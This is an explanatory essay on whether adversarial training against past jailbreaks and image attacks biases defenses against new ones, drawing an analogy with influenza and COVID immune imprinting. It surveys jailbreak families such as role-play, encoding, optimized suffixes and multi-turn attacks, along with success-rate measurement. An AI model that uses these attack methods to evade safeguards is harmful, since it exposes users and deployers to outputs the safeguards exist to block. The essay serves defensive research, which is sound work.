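# Does adversarial training on past attacks bias defenses against new ones?

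## What would it mean for old attacks to bias a defense?

Adversarial training is meant to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. A developer builds inputs that make the model fail, then trains it on those inputs with the right answers. Much of the early work concerned image classifiers. Developers now use versions of the method to protect language models against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give help it would normally refuse.

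Developers can only train a model on attacks that somebody has already found, and attackers keep finding new ones. Training on old attacks might fail to help against new ones, or it might bias the model toward the old attacks in a way that makes new ones harder to handle. The second possibility resembles immune imprinting, in which a first infection can shape later immune responses. The two possibilities are easy to confuse, and it takes different experiments to tell them apart.

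### Training against an attacker

An image classifier that labels a photo correctly can mislabel the same photo after a change too small for a person to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's problem as a minimum wrapped around a maximum:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the data. The attacker's change to the image is δ, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, for instance all changes that shift each pixel by at most a small fixed amount. For each image, the attacker picks the permitted change that increases the loss most (the inner maximum). In training, the defender picks the parameters that make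 the average worst-case loss as small as possible (the outer minimum).

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training approximates it. The developer runs an attack on each batch of images, then adjusts the parameters as if the altered images were ordinary training data. A fast attack takes one step in the direction that raises the loss. A stronger one, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and pulls the result back inside S after each. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against the multi-step attack kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits, and 46% on small color photographs, against the strongest attacks in their tests.

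If the loss is small for every change in S, no attack inside S can succeed, but this guarantees nothing about attacks outside S. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a plain-language essay about this work, points out that adversarial training needs a model of what the attacker is allowed to do. Developers can specify the allowed changes to pixels, but nobody can specify the set of all prompts that might get round a language model. Developers therefore use a list of known attacks instead, and the model may be vulnerable to attacks missing from that list.

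### Families of jailbreak

An attack family is a group of attacks that work by the same method. Role-play attacks wrap a harmful request in a story or assign the model a character who has no rules. Rewriting and encoding attacks paraphrase the request, translate it into a language that safety training barely covered, or put it in a cipher the model can decode. Optimized suffixes are strings of characters, often gibberish to a reader, that a search algorithm selects because adding them to the request makes the model more likely to comply. In automated rewriting, a second language model drafts a prompt and revises it based on the target's responses. Multi-turn attacks spread the request over a conversation in which no single message has to look alarming.

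There is no agreed way to sort attacks into kinds. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts 17 attack methods into six kinds, mostly by how the attacker produces the prompt. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) sorts single-turn attacks by how they get past the model's safeguards, into four families, eight categories and seventeen finer mechanisms. *SoK* (2026), a scheme for prompt-injection attacks, splits the MLCommons encoding category across several classes and excludes automated search because it treats it as a way of finding prompts rather than a kind of prompt. An attack that is new under one scheme may therefore be a variant of a training attack under another, in which case stopping it is weaker evidence than it seems that the defense works against new attacks.

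Some families are also much more common than others. In the red-teaming exercise reported in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), 51.0% of the adversarial dialogues used impersonation or fiction. Role-play also often succeeded: Maple and colleagues measured unsafe responses to 35.7% of role-play and template attacks, compared with 12.0 to 14.9% for encoding, direct overrides and small perturbations of the text. So if early attacks do anchor defenses, a good guess is that role-play is the anchor.

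### Measuring a defense

For image classifiers, the basic measure is robust accuracy, the share of inputs the model still labels correctly under a given attack. For several attacks, union accuracy counts an input only if the model labels it correctly under every one of them. A classifier with 60% robust accuracy against each of two attacks could have a union accuracy anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how many images it mislabels under both.

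For language models, the standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the harmful output. Maple and colleagues add a baseline by giving the model the same requests without an attack. Across eight open-weight models, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack, and they call the difference of 7.57 points the Resilience Gap. Three of the models were safer under attack than without it. One explanation they offer is that these models refuse when they detect the text an attack puts around a request, whatever the request is. Training on familiar jailbreaks could easily produce that behavior, which would look like robustness. Putting harmless requests inside the same text and counting the refusals would test this explanation.

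Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that success rates from different studies often cannot be compared. One problem is that the rule for counting successes can differ. In a comparison they examine, one attack counted as successful if any of 392 sampled responses was harmful, while the other got a single try. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

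The other problem is the judge, usually a language model, that decides whether a response was harmful. If the judge catches a share t of the harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, the measured success rate will average t·a + f·(1 − a), where a is the true rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%.

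Real judges vary widely in accuracy. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges with human labels. The best agreed with the labels 92.3% of the time on one dataset and wrongly flagged 5.8% of failed attacks. The MLCommons judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses in calibration. At that error rate, even a perfectly safe model would score about 38%, double the benchmark's overall figure, so the judge's errors must depend heavily on which responses it grades. Every test below subtracts one model's success rate from another's, so each test needs the same counting rule for both models and a separate check of the judge on each.

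### Four claims

*Weak transfer* means that training on old attacks gives little protection against new ones. To test for it, a researcher runs a held-out attack, one not used in training, against both the defended model and a copy that had no adversarial training. If the attack succeeds about as often on both, transfer is weak. A model trained on all attack families, including the held-out one, is a useful second reference. If that model also fails, the problem is that the attack is hard to defend against, not that transfer is weak.

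*Negative transfer* is a stronger form of bias, in which a model trained on old attacks does worse against new ones than a copy without that training, by more than noise would explain. This could happen if training taught the model that requests without the wrapping used in old attacks are safe.

An *order effect* exists if, with the same attacks and the same amount of training, the result depends on which attack came first. To test for one, researchers can train one copy of a model on attack family A and then B, train another on B and then A, and compare them. Each order needs several runs, because training involves chance and even two runs in the same order will differ somewhat. A model trained on A and B mixed together shows what the same data yield with no order. An order effect fits the comparison with immunity only if the first family has the larger effect. Neural networks are prone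 to forgetting, the loss of protection against earlier attacks after training on later ones, which favors the *last* family instead.

*Slowed learning* means that a model trained on old attacks needs more examples to learn to resist a new one than a model without that training. It is measured by counting how many examples of the new family each model needs before the attack success rate falls below a fixed level. This is arguably the claim that matters most to a developer who patches a deployed system, because a defense's failure on a new attack is manageable if it can learn the attack from twenty examples.

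### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer has 1,000 role-play attacks and 1,000 encoding attacks to train on, and holds out multi-turn attacks for testing. Each cell shows the attack success rate over 400 attempts. The numbers are invented.

| Training | Role-play | Encoding | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Role-play, then encoding | 8% | 5% | 52% |
| Encoding, then role-play | 6% | 7% | 51% |
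| All three families at once | 7% | 6% | 9% |

Training on the two old attack families lowers the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 60% to 51 or 52%. Training on all three families lowers it to 9%, so a model can learn to resist multi-turn attacks, and the old training achieved eight or nine points of that 51-point reduction. This is weak transfer rather than negative transfer, because both defended models still do better than the untrained one.

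The two orders differ by a single point on multi-turn attacks. With 400 attempts per cell, the standard error on a difference between two rates near 50% is about 3.5 points, so one point is no sign of an order effect. (The two-point differences in the other columns, where the family trained first does slightly worse, would hint at forgetting if they held up over repeated runs.)

If the encoding-first model had instead scored 25% on multi-turn attacks, order would matter a great deal, but the role-play-first row would look exactly the same. A researcher who had run only that row could not tell whether order mattered. In either case, the table doesn't show whether the old training slows later learning. To find out, the researcher would have to train both the defended and the untrained model on multi-turn attacks. The old training would have slowed learning if the defended model needed 600 examples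 to get below 10% and the untrained model needed 200, but not if both needed 200.

A poor score on a new attack therefore establishes weak transfer at most. It is no evidence that the old attacks biased the defense.

### Has anyone run the order-swapped test?

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have trained the same language model on the same two jailbreak families in both orders, with equal data, and tested both versions on a third family, though several come close.

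Sood, Gungor and Rosing (2026), in *COPA*, trained a model on nine kinds of prompt injection (instructions planted in text the model processes), one kind after another, and held out six more. They report backward transfer, which is the share of attacks of each earlier kind blocked at the end of the sequence minus the share blocked just after the model learned that kind, averaged over kinds. Their method scored +0.028, so the model forgot nothing on average, while a variant with a different training objective scored −0.231. Backward transfer measures forgetting and doesn't compare training orders. They used only one order, from simple attacks to complex ones, so any difference between early and late kinds could be due to difficulty.

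Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, nearly measured whether training on earlier attacks slows learning of new ones. Their detector, a separate classifier that flags jailbreak attempts, needed between 2 and 38 updates to reach its best performance on each of ten attack types, with a median of 2. But they restarted it from the same checkpoint for every type, so these counts can't show any effect of earlier types. They also trained one detector on all ten types in sequence without restarting, but for that run they report the share of attacks blocked (100%, or 98% with early stopping), not the number of updates. Comparing the update counts from the two setups would have tested for slowed learning.

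*Test-Time Immunization* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the most suggestive results. Its defense, which fine-tunes the model on each jailbreak it detects, was tested against MM-SafetyBench and the simpler FigStep, two attacks that hide the request in an image. Training on MM-SafetyBench alone cut FigStep's success rate from 100% to 0.0%, while training on FigStep alone cut MM-SafetyBench's only from 99.8% to 84.3%. These results show uneven transfer between two models that each saw one attack, not an effect of the order in which a model sees attacks. The only sequence reported is FigStep, then MM-SafetyBench, then FigStep again, with success rates of 1.4%, 6.6% and 0.0%. No run starts with MM-SafetyBench and moves on to FigStep.

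Still, the 6.6% could reflect slower learning after FigStep training. A model without that training let through only 1.0% of MM-SafetyBench attempts before the defense caught up. This evidence is thin because the two runs may have used different numbers of prompts, and the same number of early failures would be a smaller percentage of a longer run. Yu and colleagues do not discuss the difference, and nobody appears to have investigated it since.

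Swapping the order has precedent. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) includes a second task order as a routine check, though its tasks are ordinary, such as classifying news and summarizing articles. Computing time isn't much of an obstacle either, at least for detectors. Initially training Yang and colleagues' detector took an hour and a half on a single graphics card, and each new attack type added about 50 prompts.

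## What does immunology show about first exposures?

The influenza virus changes a little every year, and most people catch several versions of it over a lifetime. In the 1940s and 1950s, the American epidemiologist Thomas Francis and his colleagues tested people for antibodies, proteins that bind to a virus and can block it, against different versions. Adults tended to have the most antibody against the strains of their childhood, even after catching newer ones. In 1960 Francis named this pattern original antigenic sin (an antigen is anything the immune system recognizes). *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* reprints his description of it: "The imprint established by the original virus infection governs the antibody response thereafter."

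*Immune history and influenza virus susceptibility* (Cobey and Hensley, 2017) reviews the early data. In 1947, a new variant of H1N1 influenza infected college students, some of whom had been vaccinated against an older strain a few months earlier. Both vaccinated and unvaccinated students had more antibody against the old strain than against the new one. Early in the infection, the vaccinated students had more antibody against the old strain than the unvaccinated students did. But the two groups had similar levels of antibody against the new strain, so the vaccine had biased the response toward the old strain without measurably weakening the response to the new one.

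In later blood samples from 1,250 Michigan residents, older people again had more antibody against older strains. Jensen and colleagues then studied the antibodies produced after a second exposure, in immunized people and in ferrets infected with one strain after another. A large share of these antibodies also bound earlier strains, and relatively few were specific to the later one.

### Sin, imprinting, seniority and back-boosting

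Immunologists use several overlapping terms for these findings, of which *original antigenic sin* is the narrowest. In 2018 Henry, Palm, Krammer and Wilson reviewed the evidence for and against it in influenza and concluded that Francis had described a pattern in blood tests in which antibody levels against the first strain stay higher than levels against later strains, even after exposure to those strains. In *Immune Imprinting Across Respiratory Virus Infection, Vaccination, and Passive Immunization*, Szuster-Ciesielska (2026) adopts this definition because people had used the phrase for decades to mean the pattern, its cause and its presumed harm all at once, even though someone can show the pattern and still be well protected.

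*Immune imprinting* is a broader term. Szuster-Ciesielska defines it as a bias in later responses toward what the first exposure established, and separates it from ordinary cross-reactive memory, which recognizes related strains without favoring the first. Viboud, Gostic and colleagues (2020) don't make this distinction in *Beyond clinical trials*, where they use "imprinting" for any way in which early-life exposures shape and limit later responses.

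*Antigenic seniority* means that the earlier in life a person was exposed to a strain, the stronger their immune response to it. *First Impressions Matter* traces the term to Lessler and colleagues in 2012. The concept fits some modern data better than Francis's doctrine does, because the H3N2 studies that Cobey and Hensley cite found more antibody against older strains, but not always the most against strains encountered in childhood.

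*Back-boosting* is a rise in antibodies against old strains after exposure to a new one. Fonville and colleagues followed 69 people for six years and sampled 225 people before and after vaccination. They tested the blood samples against H3N2 viruses spanning 43 years of evolution. Antibody levels rose even against strains very different from the one people had just been exposed to. Back-boosting can occur without a bias toward the first strain, because a response could raise antibodies against old and new strains equally.

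### How old memory crowds out new responses

A B cell is an immune cell whose receptors fit one particular shape. Epitopes are the parts of a virus that these receptors can fit. A first infection activates naive B cells, which have not encountered their target before. Many of them multiply and mutate in germinal centers, structures in the lymph nodes where the cells that bind best outcompete the rest. The selected cells become plasma cells, which can secrete antibody for years, or memory B cells, which remain in the body and can respond if the virus returns.

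When a related strain arrives with some old epitopes and some new ones, memory cells that fit the old epitopes respond faster than naive cells and need less stimulation. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanisms Underlying the Induction of Immunological Imprinting by RNA Viruses* that memory cells take three to five days to produce large quantities of antibody, while naive cells take seven to ten days to activate, expand and form germinal centers. Memory cells also use up much of the limited supply of viral fragments and T cell help that all B cells need. Antibodies left over from the first infection clear some of the new virus and cover parts of the rest, so fewer naive cells encounter the new epitopes.

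The response is then fast and large, but it mostly targets what the two strains have in common. Cobey and Hensley illustrate the risk with three imaginary strains. Strain 1 has a red and a purple epitope, and the people it infects make antibodies to both. In strain 2, the purple epitope has turned green. Older people respond mainly to the red epitope, which their immune systems already recognize, and get only mildly ill. Children, infected for the first time, make antibodies to both red and green. In strain 3, the red epitope has turned blue. This strain escapes the older people's antibodies, but the children's antibodies to green still stop it.

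Something like this happened in the 2013–14 influenza season. Many middle-aged people had antibodies focused on a region that the H1N1 viruses of the late 1970s shared with the 2009 pandemic virus. These antibodies helped them in 2009, but when the region mutated, middle-aged people fell ill disproportionately often. Cobey and Hensley call this an opportunity cost because the old antibodies had protected people in this group, who therefore missed the chance to develop others. Szuster-Ciesielska cites figures showing that, two seasons later, the vaccine was 22% effective against H1N1 in adults born from 1958 to 1979 and 61% effective in everyone else.

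An old immune response doesn't always crowd out a new one. Leftover antibodies cover the old epitopes best, so B cells that fit other epitopes face less competition. In mice, Schiepers and colleagues found that this shifted the second response from old epitopes toward changed ones. An adjuvant, an additive that strengthens the response to a vaccine, can also help. Szuster-Ciesielska describes a 2026 study in which one dose of H1N1 vaccine with an adjuvant raised antibodies against H5N1 avian influenza 3.7-fold and removed the differences between birth-year groups. A seasonal vaccine without the adjuvant raised them 1.3-fold.

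### The antigenic distance model

How much the old response interferes depends partly on antigenic distance, which is how differently the immune system recognizes two strains. Laboratories estimate it by testing how much less effectively antibodies against one strain block the other.

In 1999 Derek Smith and colleagues proposed that antigenic distance could explain why studies of repeated influenza vaccination had produced conflicting results. *Modeling the Effects of Updating the Influenza Vaccine* (Smith, Lapedes and colleagues, 2000) explains the idea with a diagram. Every strain and every B cell is a point in an abstract space, and a cell binds a strain more strongly the closer they are. Each strain stimulates the cells within a certain radius, its "ball of stimulation". A first vaccine produces memory cells and antibodies throughout its ball. If a second vaccine's ball overlaps with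 the first, antibodies in the overlap remove part of the second vaccine before it can stimulate new cells in the rest of its ball.

If the next epidemic strain is close to the first vaccine, the old antibodies clear it. But if it is close to the second vaccine and too far from the first for the old antibodies to work, the person has few useful antibodies despite two vaccinations. The second vaccine alone would have protected them. The model thus predicts interference when the two vaccines are close together and the first is far from the epidemic strain.

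An earlier simulation by Smith, Forrest and colleagues, in *Modeling the Effects of Prior Infection on Vaccine Efficacy*, shows the size of the effect. It represents receptors as strings of 20 symbols and measures distance as the number of symbols that differ. The vaccine was always two symbols away from the epidemic strain and protected 50% of simulated individuals when they had no earlier infection. Other individuals first had an infection with one of 31 strains at various distances. These are the results when the first strain was five symbols from the epidemic strain:

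| Distance from first strain to vaccine | New memory cells from the vaccine, relative to no first infection | Protected against the epidemic strain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66% | 45% |
| 4 | 79% | 56% |
| 5 | 94% | 55% |
| 6 | 96% | 56% |
| 7 | 100% | 61% |

The closest first strain cut the vaccine's production of new memory cells by a third, and protection was 16 percentage points lower than with the most distant one. The evidence is weaker that a first infection ever left vaccinated individuals worse off than no first infection. The 50% baseline comes from 120 simulated individuals, so its standard error is about 4.6 points, and the gap between 45% and 50% could be chance. Across all 31 first strains, protection after vaccination ranged from 40% to 100%.

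Of the four claims about adversarial training, this most resembles slowed learning, because the old exposure reduces how much the immune system learns from the next one. It isn't negative transfer, because a first infection five symbols away protected 10% of unvaccinated individuals, while everyone with no earlier infection and no vaccine developed disease. The simulation also doesn't test for an order effect, since Smith and colleagues never swapped the first strain and the vaccine.

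The 1999 model predicted fairly well how repeat vaccination would compare with first-time vaccination in real outbreaks. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the observed values, though for only a handful of outbreaks, and it did not accurately predict absolute efficacy. In the 2000 simulations, updating the vaccine by even a small antigenic step improved protection in people who had received the old one, including against epidemic strains that were closer to the old vaccine than to the new one.

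### Repeated vaccination in people

Skowronski and colleagues tested the hypothesis on three Canadian H3N2 epidemics in *Serial Vaccination and the Antigenic Distance Hypothesis*. They compared vaccination among patients who tested positive and negative for influenza to estimate how much the vaccine reduced the odds of illness. In 2014–15 the vaccine strain was the same as the year before, but the epidemic strain had drifted away from it. Szuster-Ciesielska reports that effectiveness was 65% in people vaccinated only that season and −33% in people vaccinated in both seasons. The hypothesis predicts interference in just this situation, and none appeared in seasons when the vaccine strain had changed or when the epidemic strain and both years' vaccine strains were similar.

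A negative figure means more illness than among the unvaccinated, which on its own would suggest negative transfer, but the pooled evidence shows a milder effect. *Does repeated influenza vaccination attenuate effectiveness?*, a meta-analysis by Jones-Gray and colleagues, compared people vaccinated in two successive seasons with people vaccinated only in the current one. Effectiveness in the repeat group was 18 percentage points lower for H3N2, 9 points lower for pandemic H1N1 and 7 points lower for influenza B. The repeat group was still better protected than unvaccinated people. *Epidemiological Studies to Support the Development of Next Generation Influenza Vaccines* likewise notes that people who skip vaccination in both seasons typically have the highest risk.

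People who get vaccinated every year may differ from those who don't in ways these studies fail to capture. *Repeated vaccination against matched H3N2 influenza virus gives less protection* found the same direction of effect in ferrets, where self-selection can't explain it. The cause is still unsettled. Antigenic distance, imprinting and the clearing of vaccine by existing antibodies could all lower effectiveness, and Szuster-Ciesielska notes that the studies in people can't cleanly separate them. *Repeated influenza vaccination results in blunting rather than back-boosting of antibody responses* (2026) reports weaker responses to H3N2, so back-boosting isn't guaranteed.

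### Birth year and avian influenza

The best-known evidence that early exposure can protect people decades later comes from H5N1 and H7N9, two avian viruses that sometimes infect humans. Severe H5N1 cases were concentrated in younger people and H7N9 cases in older people. One possible explanation is that early exposure protects people against viruses with a similar hemagglutinin, a protein on the virus's surface that comes in two main groups. H5N1 and the seasonal viruses that circulated in the decades before 1968 belong to group 1, while H7N9 and the H3N2 virus that took over in 1968 belong to group 2.

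Gostic and colleagues (2016) gathered all reported human cases of H5N1 and H7N9 and inferred each person's likely first influenza infection from their birth year. They found that birth year explained who became severely ill better than age did. Szuster-Ciesielska reports that people first infected by a group 1 virus had a 75% lower risk of severe H5N1 and an 80% lower risk of dying from it than people first infected by a group 2 virus. Early group 2 infection gave comparable protection against H7N9.

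Later work complicates the rule. *Birth imprinting effects on the antibody responses of H7N9 patients* (2026) found signs of recalled memory in H7N9 patients who were probably first exposed to an H2 virus, which is in group 1. Higher levels of some of the recalled antibodies were associated with milder disease. Viboud and colleagues report that protection against seasonal influenza depends on the subtype of the first infection, not its group.

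Gostic's study is strong evidence that immune memory from past exposures can help against a virus the person has never encountered, but it doesn't show that favoring the first exposure helps. As Szuster-Ciesielska points out, showing that would require a comparison with people who had equally good memory but no bias toward the first strain.

### Coronavirus boosters

With SARS-CoV-2, researchers could follow imprinting in individual cells. Most vaccinated people were first exposed to the original strain's spike, the protein the virus uses to enter cells. Omicron, which emerged in late 2021, had more than thirty changes in its spike. Kaku and colleagues studied people who caught Omicron after three doses of the original vaccine. Of the B cells that recognized the part of the spike that attaches to human cells, 65 to 83% recognized both strains. Soon after infection, the researchers detected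 none that recognized only Omicron.

Updating the COVID vaccine shifted the immune response away from the original strain less than one might expect. Alsoussi and colleagues sampled people's lymph nodes and found that boosters with older spikes drew mostly on existing families of B cells, while an Omicron-only booster also brought in a few new ones. The 2023 vaccine against the XBB.1.5 variant left out the original strain, yet Tortorici and colleagues found that memory cells from the original spike still dominated the response, although that response did neutralize current variants.

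In another study of the XBB.1.5 vaccine, neutralizing antibodies rose 18.4-fold in people who had skipped the previous booster and 6.2-fold in those who had taken it. The smaller rise could be due to the extra exposure to the original spike, which that booster also contained, or to the shorter time since the last dose (361 days, compared with 707 for those who skipped the booster). The researchers couldn't fully separate the two explanations.

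A second exposure to Omicron seems to weaken imprinting more than the first. Yisimayi and colleagues studied mice and people with known exposure histories. After one Omicron infection, more than half of people's antibodies targeted epitopes that the strains shared but where binding did little to block the virus. After a second Omicron exposure, the share was about 20%. They suggest that the first exposure recruits some Omicron-specific cells and the second expands them. Some imprinting remained after the second exposure.

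Existing immune memory can also improve. Malladi and colleagues found that memory cells returned to germinal centers after a booster and mutated further, and one of the resulting antibodies neutralized every variant they tested. Updated boosters also remain useful. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COVID-19 mRNA vaccines*, cite Danish data in which a booster adapted to the JN.1 variant was 70.2% effective against hospitalization and 76.2% effective against death.

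### How common is real harm?

Immunologists still disagree about how much imprinting from first exposures limits later protection. Lin and colleagues, who are among the more pessimistic, largely blame imprinting when updated influenza and COVID-19 vaccines protect less than expected. Cobey and Hensley found minimal evidence that people with earlier immunity to influenza are more susceptible than people with none. In an interview, the immunologist Jonathan Yewdell said of original antigenic sin, "It's memory. That's all it is." Ma and colleagues think that imprinting clearly exists, but that it is still an open question when it constrains more than it helps.

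The two sides disagree partly because they make different comparisons. A person with imprinted immune memory is usually better off than a person with no memory, but may still be worse off than someone with the same amount of memory and no bias toward the first strain. Both could easily be true, but researchers can't test the second comparison because they can't produce a person with unbiased memory.

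In at least one clear case, a first exposure did more harm than none. Infants who received a 1966 vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus, a common childhood infection, were several times as likely as unvaccinated infants to need hospital care when they later caught the virus. The harm came from a flaw in the vaccine rather than from later changes in the virus. The manufacturing process had deformed a viral protein, so the infants made antibodies to the wrong shape, and their T cells also responded in a harmful way.

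### Four predictions for trained models

If adversarial training works like immune memory, we should expect four things. We infer all four from the comparison, since the immunology findings are not themselves evidence about neural networks.

First exposures should influence a model's defenses more than later ones. A model trained against role-play attacks and then encoding attacks should stay more oriented toward role-play than one trained in the opposite order. The closest immunological precedent is from the 1950s, when Davenport and Hennessy observed that one vaccination could suppress children's response to another, depending on the order. This prediction is tentative, since even in influenza the strongest response isn't always to the first strain. Some neural networks show a primacy bias, in which early training data has too much influence, but forgetting reduces that influence.

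Any penalty should depend on the distance between attacks. Smith's model suggests that it should be largest when the first two attacks are similar and the test attack is close to the second but far from the first. Unrelated attacks should show weak transfer and little interference. Machine learning has a plausible mechanism for this. Training examples that a model already handles well change its parameters little, so if training on one attack has taught the model to refuse a similar one, it will learn little more from training on the second. This resembles antibodies clearing a vaccine before it can stimulate new cells. A test would need a measure of distance between attacks, such as how much training on one reduces the success of another. Researchers should measure this on models not used in the test, or they risk defining distance by the result they want to predict.

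Repeated exposure to variants should weaken the bias, though more copies of the old attack shouldn't have the same effect. If the Omicron results carry over, a first batch of examples from a new attack family might mostly reinforce old behavior, and a second batch might help more. A researcher who tested the model after only one batch would then overestimate how lasting the bias is.

On new attacks that share features with old ones, a model adversarially trained on the old attacks should usually do better than a model without adversarial training, even if the training has biased it. If it did worse, that negative transfer would depart from the usual pattern in immunology, where memory of an earlier exposure helps against related ones.

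### Where the comparison fails

A person can't undo a first infection, but a developer can go back to a model from before its adversarial training, or start from scratch, and train on all the known attacks mixed together. This may be expensive for a large model, but it would let the developer avoid any harmful effect of the order in which the model saw the attacks. It also gives researchers the unbiased comparison that immunologists lack.

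Forgetting is a more serious problem for neural networks than for immune systems. Memory B cells from a first infection can persist alongside the cells that respond to later ones, but when a network learns a new attack, training may change the same parameters that stored its response to the old one.

Attackers also differ from viruses. Influenza mutates at random, and the variants that escape people's antibodies spread. A person attacking a model can study what it refuses, guess what its training missed and design the next attempt around that. People born in different years are vulnerable to different strains, which gives a human population some protection. But every copy of a deployed model has the same weaknesses, so an attacker who finds a gap left by old training can use it against all of them.

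## Does training an image classifier against one attack protect it against others?

In the main experiments, which date from 2016 to 2023, training an image classifier against one attack usually gave it some protection against others, though sometimes very little. In a few experiments it made the classifier worse. Most of the networks were small by today's standards. Much of the evidence on transfer between attacks comes from image classifiers, because researchers can define an attack on an image exactly and generate as many examples as they need.

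### Ways to alter an image

Most attacks keep the norm of the change, a measure of its overall size, within a limit called ε. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, so an L∞ attack can alter every pixel slightly. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes to all the pixels, so an L1 attack can alter a few pixels a lot. The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes, falls in between.

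Other attacks don't fit this scheme. Spatial attacks rotate, shift or warp the image. Color attacks change its hues, and some attacks overlay fog or snow and adjust the pattern to mislead the classifier as much as possible. Shifting a photo by three pixels is barely noticeable to a person, but it changes many pixel values by large amounts, so it lies far outside the set of changes that L∞ training covers.

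### One-step training and multi-step attacks

The fast one-step attack described earlier computes its altered image as

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The sign of the gradient ∇ₓ L sets the direction in which each pixel moves, and ε sets how far. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of photos, with a variant that pushes each image toward the class the network considers least likely. They then ran multi-step attacks on it. These are the shares of images the networks labeled correctly when each pixel could change by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255:

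| Attack | No adversarial training | One-step training |
|---|---|---|
| One-step, toward the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Multi-step, toward the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Multi-step, away from the correct class | 25.9% | 23.2% |

The network did nearly as well against the attack used in training as on unaltered photos, but the training gave it almost no protection against the multi-step attack that pushes its prediction toward the least likely class.

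In the last row, the trained network did worse than the undefended one, which is technically negative transfer. It did worse at all four attack sizes, by 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points. With 50,000 test images, the choice of images can't explain a gap that large. But the trained network was also 0.9 points less accurate on unaltered photos, which may explain part of the gap, and a second training run might have given a different figure.

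Robustness could fail to transfer even between different sizes of the same attack. When Kurakin and colleagues kept the perturbation size ε fixed during training, the network became robust only to that value, so they picked a new ε at random for each image.

### How a model can beat the attack without becoming robust

The one-step attack computes its change from the correct label, so the altered image contains a trace of that label, which a network can learn to recognize. Kurakin and colleagues named this label leaking, after finding that networks trained on the attack were *more* accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones. The effect disappeared with attacks that don't use the correct label. It also disappeared with multi-step attacks, presumably because their changes are less predictable. Maple and colleagues suspected that a language model was refusing requests in reaction to the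 text around them, which would be a similar shortcut.

Gradient masking is a more likely explanation for the table above than label leaking, which can hardly explain it because the training attack there didn't use the correct label. A one-step attack measures the slope of the loss at the original image and changes the image as if that slope stayed the same over the whole step. Training can make this attack fail by lowering the loss for all nearby images, which is real robustness. It can also make the attack fail by bending the loss surface sharply around each training image, so that the slope there no longer points toward the harmful changes. An attack that measures the slope again after each small step can still find those changes.

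*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) measures how much one-step and multi-step attacks raise a network's loss over the course of training. In networks trained on one-step attacks, the two raised the loss by similar amounts at first, but by the end the multi-step attack raised it much more. Networks trained on multi-step attacks never developed this gap.

A random step can also expose the problem. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes an attack by Tramèr and colleagues that first moves the image in a random direction and then takes a shorter gradient step. It fooled networks with one-step training more often than the full gradient step did. A random move shouldn't help an attacker unless the gradient at the original image is misleading. In *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018), adding random starts to one-step training prevented the problem.

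Kurakin and colleagues had tried training on multi-step attacks without success, and suspected that they needed much larger networks. Mądry and colleagues succeeded a year later, on smaller images, and also found that network size mattered. When they ran the multi-step attack from 100,000 random starting points around the same image, the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that a network that resists this attack will resist any other attack that uses gradients to search the same set of permitted changes. This work did much to solve the problem of transferring protection to other search methods, but not to other kinds of change.

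### Transfer between kinds of change

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on five kinds of attack: L∞, L2, L1, warps, and changes to the compressed JPEG version of an image. They used a range of attack sizes for each kind and tested every network against 32 combinations of kind and size.

Training on warps transferred poorly. Beyond a certain size, training on larger warps generally made networks better at resisting large warps but worse at resisting every other kind of attack. The comparison is with networks trained on smaller warps, not with undefended networks. It therefore shows that developers can train too hard on one attack, but it doesn't show negative transfer, although it is often taken as proof that adversarial training can backfire.

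In a follow-up, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) included the missing baseline, which is the accuracy a network can achieve by training on the test attack itself. They trained networks against L∞ attacks of increasing size and tested them on six attacks not used in that training: L1, warps, JPEG changes, fog, snow, and a patterned texture called Gabor noise. They scored each network's accuracy as a percentage of the baseline for that attack.

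| Largest L∞ change in training | Score against L∞ | Average score against six other attacks | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 14.0 | 86.7% |
| 1 | 46.4 | 30.7 | 86.2% |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 | 83.9% |
| 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 | 79.8% |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 | 74.5% |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 | 70.8% |

Training on moderate L∞ attacks tripled the average score against the other attacks, but training on larger changes undid part of that gain. Lower accuracy on images in general explains some of the decline, but probably not all of it. From size 4 to size 32, accuracy on unaltered images fell by about a sixth, while the score against the other attacks fell by a quarter. A developer who tested only L∞ attacks would have chosen size 16 or 32 and not noticed the loss.

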